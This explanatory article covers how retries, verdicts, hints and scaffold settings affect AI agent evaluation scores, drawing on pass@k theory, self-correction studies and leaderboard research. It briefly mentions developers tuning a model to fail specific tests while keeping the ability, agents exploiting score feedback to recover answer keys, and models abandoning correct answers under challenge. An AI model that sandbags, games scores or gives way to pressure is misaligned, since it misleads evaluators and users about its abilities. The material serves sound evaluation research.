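# Retry Prompts and Hints: Separating an AI Agent's Own Ability from Help Given in Feedback

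## What a retry, a verdict and a hint each give the agent

Retry prompts and hints are messages sent to an AI agent during a test, after it has failed a task or stopped working on it. A retry prompt tells the agent to try again, while a hint adds information about the task. Either can turn a failure into a success, which makes test results harder to interpret. If an agent solves a problem on its third try, after a person has pointed to the faulty step, the success is due partly to the model, partly to the extra tries and partly to the person. Evaluators want to know how much each contributed, because companies and governments use such results to judge what a model can do and how tightly to guard it.

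In this field, an *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command or a piece of code. Software runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The code around the model, which supplies tools, memory, prompts and retries, is the *scaffold*. An *attempt* is one try at a task, ending in an answer. A *checker*, which may be a program, a person or a second language model with a marking scheme, decides whether the answer is right.

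*Pass@1* is the success rate on a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for sequential attempts, which is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. A Seq@K score means little unless the evaluator states what feedback the model received, because feedback can range from a single word to half the answer.

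### One failure and seven replies

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, describe a failure in TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. The model had to write a plan of at most four commands, and it wrote "go east, open chest, take spork". The chest in the next room was already open, so the game rejected the second command and the plan failed.

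An evaluator could respond to that failure with any of the seven illustrative replies below, ordered from giving no information to giving part of the solution.

| Reply | Example for the spork game | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | The original task, with the failed plan erased | Another attempt and nothing else |
| "Continue" | "Please carry on." | The earlier plan stays in view, with no word on whether it worked |
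| Verdict | "That was wrong, try again." | The plan failed |
| Location | "The second command failed." | Where to look |
| Full diagnostic | "You tried to open the chest, but it is already open." | The cause |
| Name of a method | "Examine containers before taking things from them." | A way to proceed |
| Part of the solution | "Your last command should name the chest the spork is in." | A piece of the answer |

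Real messages do not fit neatly on this scale. Ray and Goyal's plainest reply was the game's own error, "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (the count starts at zero), which already includes a verdict and a location. A second version put the location and the rejected command into labelled fields, but this added almost no information because every retry also included the rejected plan. The scores also changed little. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open-weight coding model, won 14 of 50 games with the plain error and 18 with the labelled fields.

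A third version also listed up to twelve commands that the game would accept at that point, and with it the model won 36. In the spork game, the list included the exact winning command, "take spork from type 4 chest". The model copied it into its next plan and won. The list gave the model a step of the solution in this game, even though an automatic list of valid options looks like a diagnostic.

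Failed software tests can do the same. When a program fails, Yen and colleagues show the model up to two of the failed tests, each with the function call, the expected output and the actual output. In 15 of their 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function that the task description never named. A model could pass only by guessing the name or by reading it in the feedback. On one such task, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 failed, saw the name in the error details, renamed its function without changing the logic, and passed. Yen and colleagues rightly removed these tasks from their main coding comparisons, because a failure on the first attempt measures almost nothing and a pass measures whether the model reads error messages.

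Sorting feedback by content also differs from sorting it by explicitness or source. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) orders feedback from none at all, through the output of running the code and critiques by a language model, to a plain right-or-wrong signal. That last signal is explicit and usually reliable, but it ranks near the bottom by content because it conveys very little about what to change. A critique could rank anywhere, depending on whether its author has seen the answer.

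### Three sources of a later success

If an agent fails, receives a message and then succeeds, the extra attempt may have helped, since a language model's answers vary and another try may happen to be correct. Learning that the previous answer was wrong may also have helped, or the model may have used other information in the message.

A verdict can raise an agent's score more than a retry alone, even when nobody supplies a fact about the question. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model has no idea which is right. Two independent guesses give it a 44% chance of at least one correct answer, because the second guess may repeat the first. If the model learns that its first guess was wrong and avoids it, the chance rises to 50%. With four guesses, the chance is 68% without verdicts and 100% with them.

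This is why "try again" can be informative. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems with that phrase as the only feedback. A correct answer ended the exchange, so the phrase only ever followed a wrong one. If they had sent it after every answer, it would have conveyed nothing about correctness. The information comes from the rule for when the message is sent, so a reader who sees only the prompt's text will miss it. The model also needs some way to learn the rule. Liu and colleagues' models could learn it in training, while Yen and colleagues' prompt tells the model before its first attempt that it will get feedback if that attempt fails.

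The same rule also helps without requiring the model to infer anything. A checker that stops the run at the first correct answer prevents the model from replacing it with a wrong one, as it may do when asked to look again. When the checker relies on the known solution, researchers call that solution an *oracle label*, and using one can raise a score even if the model ignores every message.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the best strategy with access to past failures does at least as well as the best strategy without it, because a strategy with access to them need not use them. But actual models can fall far short of the best strategy. After ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, one of their models gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the questions it never solved. Such training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, so it is likely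 to repeat itself unless it has also learned to react to failure. A verdict or another attempt gives a model that repeats itself this way almost no help.

The content of a feedback message matters most when its source has more information than the model. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave "student" models up to ten attempts at each problem and varied who, if anyone, commented on the failures. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, students that received comments from the best available teacher model gained 36.9 percentage points between the first attempt and the tenth. Students that wrote their own feedback gained 24.7 points. Those that saw only their earlier work, without any feedback message, gained 20.7 points, more than half of the largest gain.

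Two features of that comparison make the split less reliable. Runs end at the first correct answer, so the 20.7 points probably combine the effects of extra attempts and a verdict. Cupiał and colleagues also picked the best teacher separately for each student, which tends to inflate the 36.9. Neither point undermines their recommendation that anyone who reports gains from feedback should also report what the same model gains from repeated attempts alone.

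### Help that does not look like a hint

A transcript without hints can still contain a good deal of help, such as a saved position. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board until they are in order. After a failure, the models had up to three more attempts. In the control condition they received no feedback, but the board they were given to solve was the last valid position from the failed attempt.

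To find that position, a program had to replay the model's moves and stop just before the first illegal or repeated one. The program thus located the error and undid it, and the model never had to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle of 50 on its first attempts with the plainest prompt and nine after these silent restarts. Schepanowski and Ling themselves put the gain down mainly to saved progress and re-prompting. How much belongs to each is impossible to tell, because every condition resumed from the saved position and none went back to the original board. (Their most generous condition added a hint, the length of the shortest solution, which a search program had worked out by solving the puzzle.)

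Selecting among attempts is another kind of help. An evaluator who runs ten attempts and reports the successful one has used the checker to choose it, so the result is pass@10 whatever it is called. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the guide to a set of hacking exercises, states that a task counts as solved if any of several differently worded prompts succeeds, or any of the repeats (ten by default). A scaffold can also select without an answer key, by drawing several responses and having a second model pick one. Because the scaffold could do the same in real use, it is fair to count that selection as part of the system under test.

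Settings in the scaffold can also give the agent a retry or a verdict. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a standard agent, described in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*. If the model stops using its tools without submitting an answer, the software sends a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". The pause triggers this message, so it carries no verdict. By default the model has one submission. If an option for extra submissions is on, the software scores each answer and lets the model continue after a wrong one, which gives it a verdict from the answer key.

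These settings are easy to confuse. Until a correction on 1 May 2026, the Inspect version of 3CB used each exercise's turn limit as the number of submissions allowed, so the agent could guess again after a wrong submission. Inspect Evals also records an April update that added a sentence to the nudge for stalled models, reminding them to submit, and warns that this may lead models to submit earlier. Either change could alter a score even though the exercises and models stayed the same.

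An expert's sense of timing may be the hardest kind of help to see. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains that Inspect lets a person watch a running agent, interrupt it and send new instructions. The log records each interruption and operator message, but not why the person chose that moment. A specialist who types "keep going" when the agent is on a promising path, and "try something else" when it is not, passes on a judgement about the mathematics or code even though the messages mention neither. The specialist's decision to stay silent also gives the agent information, and the log has no entry for it.

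Comparisons between agents and people also need to account for feedback. Inspect's agent for human test-takers has a setting, off by default, that lets the person check their score while working, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*. With it on, the person can get repeated verdicts that an agent limited to one submission doesn't get.

### Three questions about capability

Whether any of this is a flaw depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. If the aim is to measure what the agent does alone, with the scaffold running and nobody supplying task-specific information, pass@1 is the most direct measure. Pass@k also involves no hints, but it is useful only when someone or something can recognise the good attempt among the bad ones.

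Another question is what the model could do if someone worked to bring out its abilities. This work, called *elicitation*, includes better prompts, better tools, larger budgets and further training. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote its guidelines to estimate the score a model could reach with a plausible amount of improvement after its initial training, even if the evaluators have not made all the improvements themselves. An evaluator may therefore repair certain easily fixed failures during the test, for instance by patching the mistake and letting the agent continue, or even count the run as a success. This helps estimate what a modest engineering effort would achieve, though someone interested in unaided performance would call it cheating.

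The remaining question is what the agent does with a knowledgeable helper. This matters to a mathematician who works with a model every day, and to a security analyst worried about skilled attackers, who can recognise a wrong turn and correct it. The result describes the agent and helper together, so it is a mistake to quote it as a property of the model alone.

Safety evaluators have a particular reason to fear scores that are too low, because a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs if a test misses a dangerous ability. METR gives three ways in which people may get more out of a model than a bare test does, and an evaluator who stops at the first formatting error will miss all of them. Somebody may steal the model, or the developer may publish it, and others can then train it further. After a wide release, many users will try many prompts. And a developer might have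 adjusted the model so that it fails the specific tests but keeps most of the underlying ability.

Scores that are too high also do harm. If an expert supplied the decisive step but the report credits the model, readers won't learn that the task still needed an expert. The report may also lead to restrictions that the model does not warrant, and a few false alarms make the next warning easier to dismiss. METR concedes that its own method can produce scores that are too low if some fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or too high if evaluators discount a failure that reflects a real limit.

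Whether a verdict counts as help also depends on whether the agent would receive one in real use. An intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, and a programmer has tests to run, so an agent in either position would receive verdicts. UK AISI defends multiple submissions on this ground, citing an engineer who tries several fixes and learns from the tests whether each one worked. For a new proof or an untried laboratory procedure, there may be no easy way to check the result, and an evaluation that reports each failure then gives the agent information its users could not. Similarly, the list of valid commands in the spork game is a tool if the scaffold would print it in every game, in use as well as in testing, but a hint if it appears only because an evaluator wanted to see the model recover.

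## How much extra attempts alone can raise a score

To claim that feedback helped an agent, an evaluator has to know how far the score would have risen if the agent had simply tried again. For a single task, elementary probability gives the answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

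An agent that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts, averaged over all its tasks.

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator could make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gave a better method. Make n attempts at each task, where n is larger than k, and count the successes, c. Then work out how often a random batch of k of those attempts would contain no success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of those batches consist only of failures. The estimate is therefore

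1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With k = 5 and three successes in ten attempts, only failures appear in 21 of the 252 possible batches of five, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 92%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any batch of k attempts is a set of k independent tries, so it contains a success with probability exactly pass@k, and averaging over all the batches only reduces the noise. Putting the observed success rate into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because they treat attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can appear more than once in a batch.

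The gain from extra attempts also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who takes both figures from one high-temperature batch will understate pass@1 and so overstate the value of retries.

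### Why the average success rate misleads

If an agent has a 60% chance per attempt of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and no chance of solving those in the other, its pass@1 is 30%. In three attempts it solves 93.6% of the first half and none of the second, so its pass@3 is 46.8%. An evaluator who assumed a 30% chance on every task would expect 1 − 0.7^3, or 65.7%. If the agent then scored 55% in three attempts with feedback, the feedback would have added about eight points, but this evaluator would conclude that it had lowered the score.

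Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to the average success rate overestimates pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For example, Chen and colleagues show three sample problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over ten attempts, the model would solve 63% of such problems on average, but the formula applied to their average success rate predicts 99%.

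*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger case, using programming-contest problems. On the hard problems, models from before September 2024 succeeded in 3.8% of attempts and solved only 7.0% of problems within ten attempts. Meng and colleagues discarded a simulation that treated the attempts as independent, which had predicted 19.6%. Newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt. Ten attempts closed very little of the gap between the generations, although the newer models also used more computation per attempt.

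Meng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to strong correlation between attempts at the same problem. Attempts can be correlated without one influencing the next. Bay and Yearick examined five separate sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, and the success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. Nearly all the correlation arose because some problems were easier for the model than others.

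Unequal difficulty also changes how the score rises with extra attempts. On a single task, each further attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual problems and attributed the much slower improvement in benchmark averages to a few tasks with tiny success chances. If success chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1). Cutting it from 10% to 5% would take ten more attempts, and cutting it to 2.5% another twenty.

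Because of those rare successes, a short run can't show how well an agent would score in a long one. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail 16 attempts in a row about 98% of the time, so the task will look much like an impossible one. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, except in special cases, the success counts from n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the benchmark has.

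Singh and Singh took records of Llama models that had tried each task 10,000 times and tested how precisely 16 attempts per task would have determined the failure rate after 1,000. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate consistent with the data was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per task, the range shrank to about 3% on the two sets of competition mathematics. A pass@1000 figure extrapolated from a handful of attempts therefore depends on an assumption about how many tasks are nearly impossible.

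### What repeated attempts have achieved

The Llama records came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the study that made repeated sampling prominent. It also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On CodeContests, a set of contest programming problems, the very small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

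Their results for Pythia, an older family of models, suggest that a high score at large k can come largely from luck. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. Much of the 57% is probably lucky guessing, because a model that small can do little of this mathematics and the checker looked only at the final answer, which is often a short number. On CodeContests, where an answer is a whole program, even 10,000 attempts could not make up for the missing ability, and every Pythia model scored zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

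Current agents also score higher when given a few more attempts. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software tasks for agents that operate a computer, includes 29 game development tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of them (37.9%) on the first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two and 18 (62.1%) within three.

The first attempt seems to have been unlucky, though. The agent solved ten of the 18 tasks on all three attempts and the other eight on one or two, so between 38 and 46 of the 87 attempts succeeded (44–53%). Chen and colleagues' estimator would calculate pass@1 from all three attempts. By that measure, the two extra attempts added between 9 and 18 points, compared with 24 when the baseline is the first attempt alone.

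### Somebody has to recognise the success

All these figures depend on a checker that can find the right attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best of k samples. Codex-S, a version of their model with extra training on short functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when selecting with the tests and 44.5% when selecting the sample the model gave the highest average probability. Selecting by probability therefore achieved about 7 points of the roughly 40-point gain possible with the tests.

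More attempts do not close the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it without the answer key. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement by any method of selecting an answer without the key was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Bay and Yearick explain that majority voting stops improving because it settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. In the 500-problem set, 256 samples included a correct answer for 88% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%.

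Checkers also make mistakes, and repeated attempts give those mistakes more chances to affect the score. If a test suite accepts one wrong program in a hundred, an agent that submits a hundred wrong programs has a 63% chance of at least one pass. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different results for the same solution. Tests can also lower the score by rejecting correct solutions. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, they rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. In a set of school mathematics problems, one answer in the key was wrong. The larger of two Llama models never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, while the smaller one gave it several times and got credit for solving the problem.

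### How verdicts give answers away

So far the attempts have been independent. If a guesser is told after each failure that the answer was wrong, it can rule that answer out, so its chance of finding the right one among m equally likely answers within k guesses is k/m. With four options, the chance is 25% after one guess, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four.

The advantage of guessing with verdicts over guessing independently shrinks quickly as m grows. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, ten guesses with verdicts have a 1% chance of including it. Ten independent guesses have almost exactly the same chance, because they rarely repeat a number.

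The agent can also get only a limited amount of information from a series of verdicts. A run that allows k attempts and stops at the first success can end in only k + 1 ways, with success on one of the k attempts or on none. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log2(N) bits, so the verdicts in a run give at most log2(k + 1) bits. Three verdicts can give 2 bits, exactly enough to identify one option out of four, which is why the guesser knows the answer after three misses. Ten verdicts can give at most about 3.5 bits, and getting 10 bits takes about a thousand verdicts.

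Because the run stops at the first success, the agent makes a new attempt only after every earlier one has failed, so the feedback before a new attempt can only be that every answer so far was wrong. An ideal agent could do just as well without this feedback by writing its k answers beforehand, planning each for the case in which the previous ones fail. Real models often don't plan like this, so a verdict may help by prompting the model to change its approach or look for a mistake, but the model has to work out the new approach or the correction itself.

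The amount of information in the verdict "wrong" depends on the task. For someone guessing among four options, the first "wrong" gives about 0.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer. For a long proof that had a 1% chance of being right, it gives about 0.015 bits. It rules out only one of an enormous number of possible proofs and does not identify which line failed. An agent that answers the four-option question correctly after three such verdicts has therefore given no evidence of knowledge, but if it proves a hard theorem after three, almost all the credit belongs to the model and the extra attempts.

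### Itemised results and numeric scores

More detailed feedback can exceed this limit. Chen and colleagues' coding problems have about eight tests each. A report showing which of eight tests passed can take 256 forms, so each attempt can reveal up to 8 bits. The number of tests passed can reveal about 3 bits, and a plain verdict at most one. Over ten attempts, the itemised report could supply 80 bits, compared with 3.5 from the verdicts. These figures exclude the content of the tests. If the feedback also shows expected outputs, as it did in Yen and colleagues' coding experiments, an agent could write a program that just returns them.

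A participant can work out a whole answer key from scores alone. If an evaluator holds n hidden true-or-false labels and reports how many each submission got right, the participant can change one label at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This reveals every label within n + 1 submissions, without the participant learning anything about the subject.

Machine-learning competitions have this problem because entrants can submit many times and see each score on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes an attack that needs no skill. The attacker submits many sets of random labels, keeps the sets that got more than half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote on each label. With k submissions and a leaderboard that uses n labels, the combined entry's leaderboard score beats chance by an amount that grows as √(k/n). In the paper's simulation,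 the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the combined entry scored well above chance on those but no better than chance on the rest.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The proof counts possible histories, much as the bound on verdicts does. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each improvement must be at least 0.1, there can be only about ten improvements, and the whole history can be described by listing when each one happened and what the new score was. For 1,000 submissions, their formula gives at most about 184 bits. Exact scores on 4,000 labels carry up to 12 bits each, so 1,000 of them could reveal up to 12,000 bits, three times the number needed to record every label. A run of verdicts that stops at success is the simplest case, because it has only one improvement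 to record.

Under the Ladder, the leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas under ordinary scoring it can grow with the square root. The protection weakens if one entrant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that requires hidden data in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when an evaluator lets several agents share their results.

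These are worst cases, and people do not always exploit the information in a score. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, because the contestants had done little overfitting to the leaderboard. This result is somewhat reassuring about human entrants, but less so about an agent trained to raise whatever score it can see.

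### Why a small hint can outweigh many attempts

The number of bits in feedback limits how much it can reveal, but doesn't measure how useful it is. If a problem has two plausible methods and only one works, a hint can name the right one with a single bit. Suppose the model would choose that method in 1% of its attempts and succeeds half the time when it does. Its pass@1 is then 0.5% without the hint and 50% with it. To reach 50% without the hint, the model would need 139 independent attempts and a checker to pick out the success.

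van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, put attempts and hints on a common scale. They treat pass@k as a form of hint with strength log2(k), so that each doubling of the number of attempts adds one unit. On that scale the 139 attempts come to about 7 units. Their curves relating accuracy to model size and hint strength fitted the pass@k results well. For predicting how larger models would score, though, extra attempts were less useful than hints that showed part of a worked solution.

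The number of extra attempts a hint is worth depends on both the model and the hint. If the model already chose the right method half the time, the same hint would save it only an attempt or two. If it never chose that method, no number of independent attempts would match the hint.

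## Studies of models correcting themselves

A retry could help more than another independent attempt if the model can find the errors in its first answer. In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could do this on reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiments and found that the gains depended on the answer key.

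### The answer key in the loop

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported improvements. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 everyday questions with five options each. HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, and they used 100 of those. After the model answered, they prompted it to review its answer and find problems, then used a second prompt to have it improve the answer.

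They ran this loop in two ways. They first followed the earlier papers and used the known answers as oracle labels, so the model reviewed an answer only if it was wrong, for at most two rounds. Then they removed the labels and had the model review every answer. They called this setting *intrinsic self-correction* because the model gets no outside information about whether or where it went wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

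| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
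| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Scores rose only with the labels, and all of them did. GPT-4 answered a sample of only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA), so its two-point gain on GSM8K comes from four questions. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 48 points higher after two rounds with labels than after two rounds without them. About 14 of those points come from mistakes that the model corrected, and the other 34 from a net loss that the labels prevented.

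Random guessing would have produced most of the 14-point gain. A wrong first answer leaves four options, and two rounds allow two more guesses, so a program that picks at random among the untried options will find the right one half the time. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, within two points of what the model achieved. For GPT-4, guessing would have reached 91.0%, compared with the model's 85.5%. GPT-4 corrected only about a fifth of its mistakes, perhaps because it was never told that its answer was wrong.

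A critique from a second model call cannot replace the answer key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that, without a new observation, such a critique is only another inference from much the same record.

Without the labels, the review prompt did the most harm on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's wrong options, which often look relevant, so a model told there may be a problem switches to one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but its changes were more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. In one example, it correctly calculated that a month of yogurt would cost $75, then wrote that it had made a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50. Other review prompts did not help either.

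### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct itself, a model must find the mistake and then repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. On the four tasks with human annotators, people without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where that step was. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for only 52.9% of the solutions.

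For the repair test, a program cut each faulty solution just before the first mistake. PaLM 2 then had up to eight tries to write a different step, and continued from there to a new answer. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task.

Tyen and colleagues also included a control that most of these studies lack, in which the program restarted the solution from a random place. This fixed between 5% and 22% of the wrong answers, so redoing part of the work helped even without a useful location. Restarting from the true location of the error made the gain 1.7 to 3.5 times as large.

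In this experiment, the program removed PaLM 2's faulty step and made the model write another, without giving it any message about the error. Schepanowski and Ling's program similarly returned models to the last valid board in the 8-puzzle. The PaLM 2 result shows that the model could often write a better step once something else had chosen where to restart, but not that it understood the error. GPT-4 was looking for PaLM 2's mistakes, not its own.

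### Unfair comparisons

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting results and found that many of the successes came from unfair comparisons. Some studies used the answer key, as Huang and colleagues had found. Others put the first answer at a disadvantage. Self-Refine, a well-known method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, included some wrongly labelled examples in the prompt for the first answer but used correct ones in the prompts for revision. Studies of harmful text often didn't tell the model to avoid it until the revision. RARR, a method for checking facts, searched the web only while revising, although a search could also have improved the first answer.

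With all these choices, the retry gets credit for help that could have come at the start. Huang and colleagues showed this with a Self-Refine task that asks for a text containing 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include every word. When they added that instruction, the first answers scored higher than Self-Refine's revised ones, and revising the new answers lowered the score.

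Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study up to May 2024 had shown prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Models also improved when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running their code.

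The survey also recommends that studies reporting that self-correction fails use a strong review prompt, because a poor one can make self-correction look worse than it is. A study that claims self-correction beats other methods should compare it with a method that uses about as much compute, such as a majority vote over several independent answers.

### "Are you sure?"

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't ask "Are you sure?" only when the model is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on seven classification tasks, whether or not their answers were right. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23.

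Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its score fell 6 points because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes this as a formula. If a is the first-answer accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

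change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

In Zhang's results for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, revision fixed 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones. But the model had started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it gained 122 right answers and lost 159. A model that is right 90% of the time gains from an unconditional retry only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

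Some much newer models still do badly when challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" in one run and "You are wrong!" in another. The table gives the number of right answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
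| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same score but showed opposite weaknesses. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after the mild question, while Claude abandoned 93 after the flat contradiction. The test used one set of questions and one wording of each challenge, so the ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere, but the losses are too large to be noise. The subject can also matter. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with plausible arguments for wrong answers, and they gave in more often on moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics.

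An evaluator's choice of which answers to challenge can therefore decide the result. GPT-5.2 fixed six wrong answers after being asked "Are you sure?" It would have finished with 139 right answers if Saadat and Nemzer had asked only about the wrong ones, but they asked about all of them, and it finished with 67. Its replies to the wrong answers would have been the same either way.

### How training changes the effect of a retry

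A bare retry contains no facts about the task, so its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to such messages. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that chat models may have learned to give in because the people who rate replies during training may prefer an apology to a reply that defends the original answer. An update to the same model can also change the response. Huang and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version almost always judged its first answer correct.

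Researchers can also train the response directly. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on artificial conversations containing challenges, which cut the model's loss of accuracy when challenged by 60%. SCoRe, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains a model on its own pairs of first and second attempts. On competition mathematics, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first, with no outside feedback. Most of the improvement came from a drop in the rate at which the model changed right answers to wrong ones, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The rate at which it fixed wrong answers rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

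Liu and colleagues trained models that had up to five attempts at each problem and received *unary feedback*, the phrase "try again" sent only after errors. The reward shrank with each attempt, and repeated answers carried a penalty. The method raised the success rate within five attempts by up to 14% compared with ordinary training on single answers. Five small models gained between 5.5 and 10.9 points on the kind of problem used in training.

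Part of that gain did not come from feedback, since the models also did better on their first attempt. But Liu and colleagues also found that training with the phrase raised peak performance by more than 8% compared with training with a blank prompt in its place. The exact wording of the phrase made little difference.

Their gains on other benchmarks are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, training with the phrase raised one model's five-attempt score from 66.8% to 85.2%. But MMLU questions have only four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would score 100%. The higher score may show only that the model had stopped repeating rejected answers.

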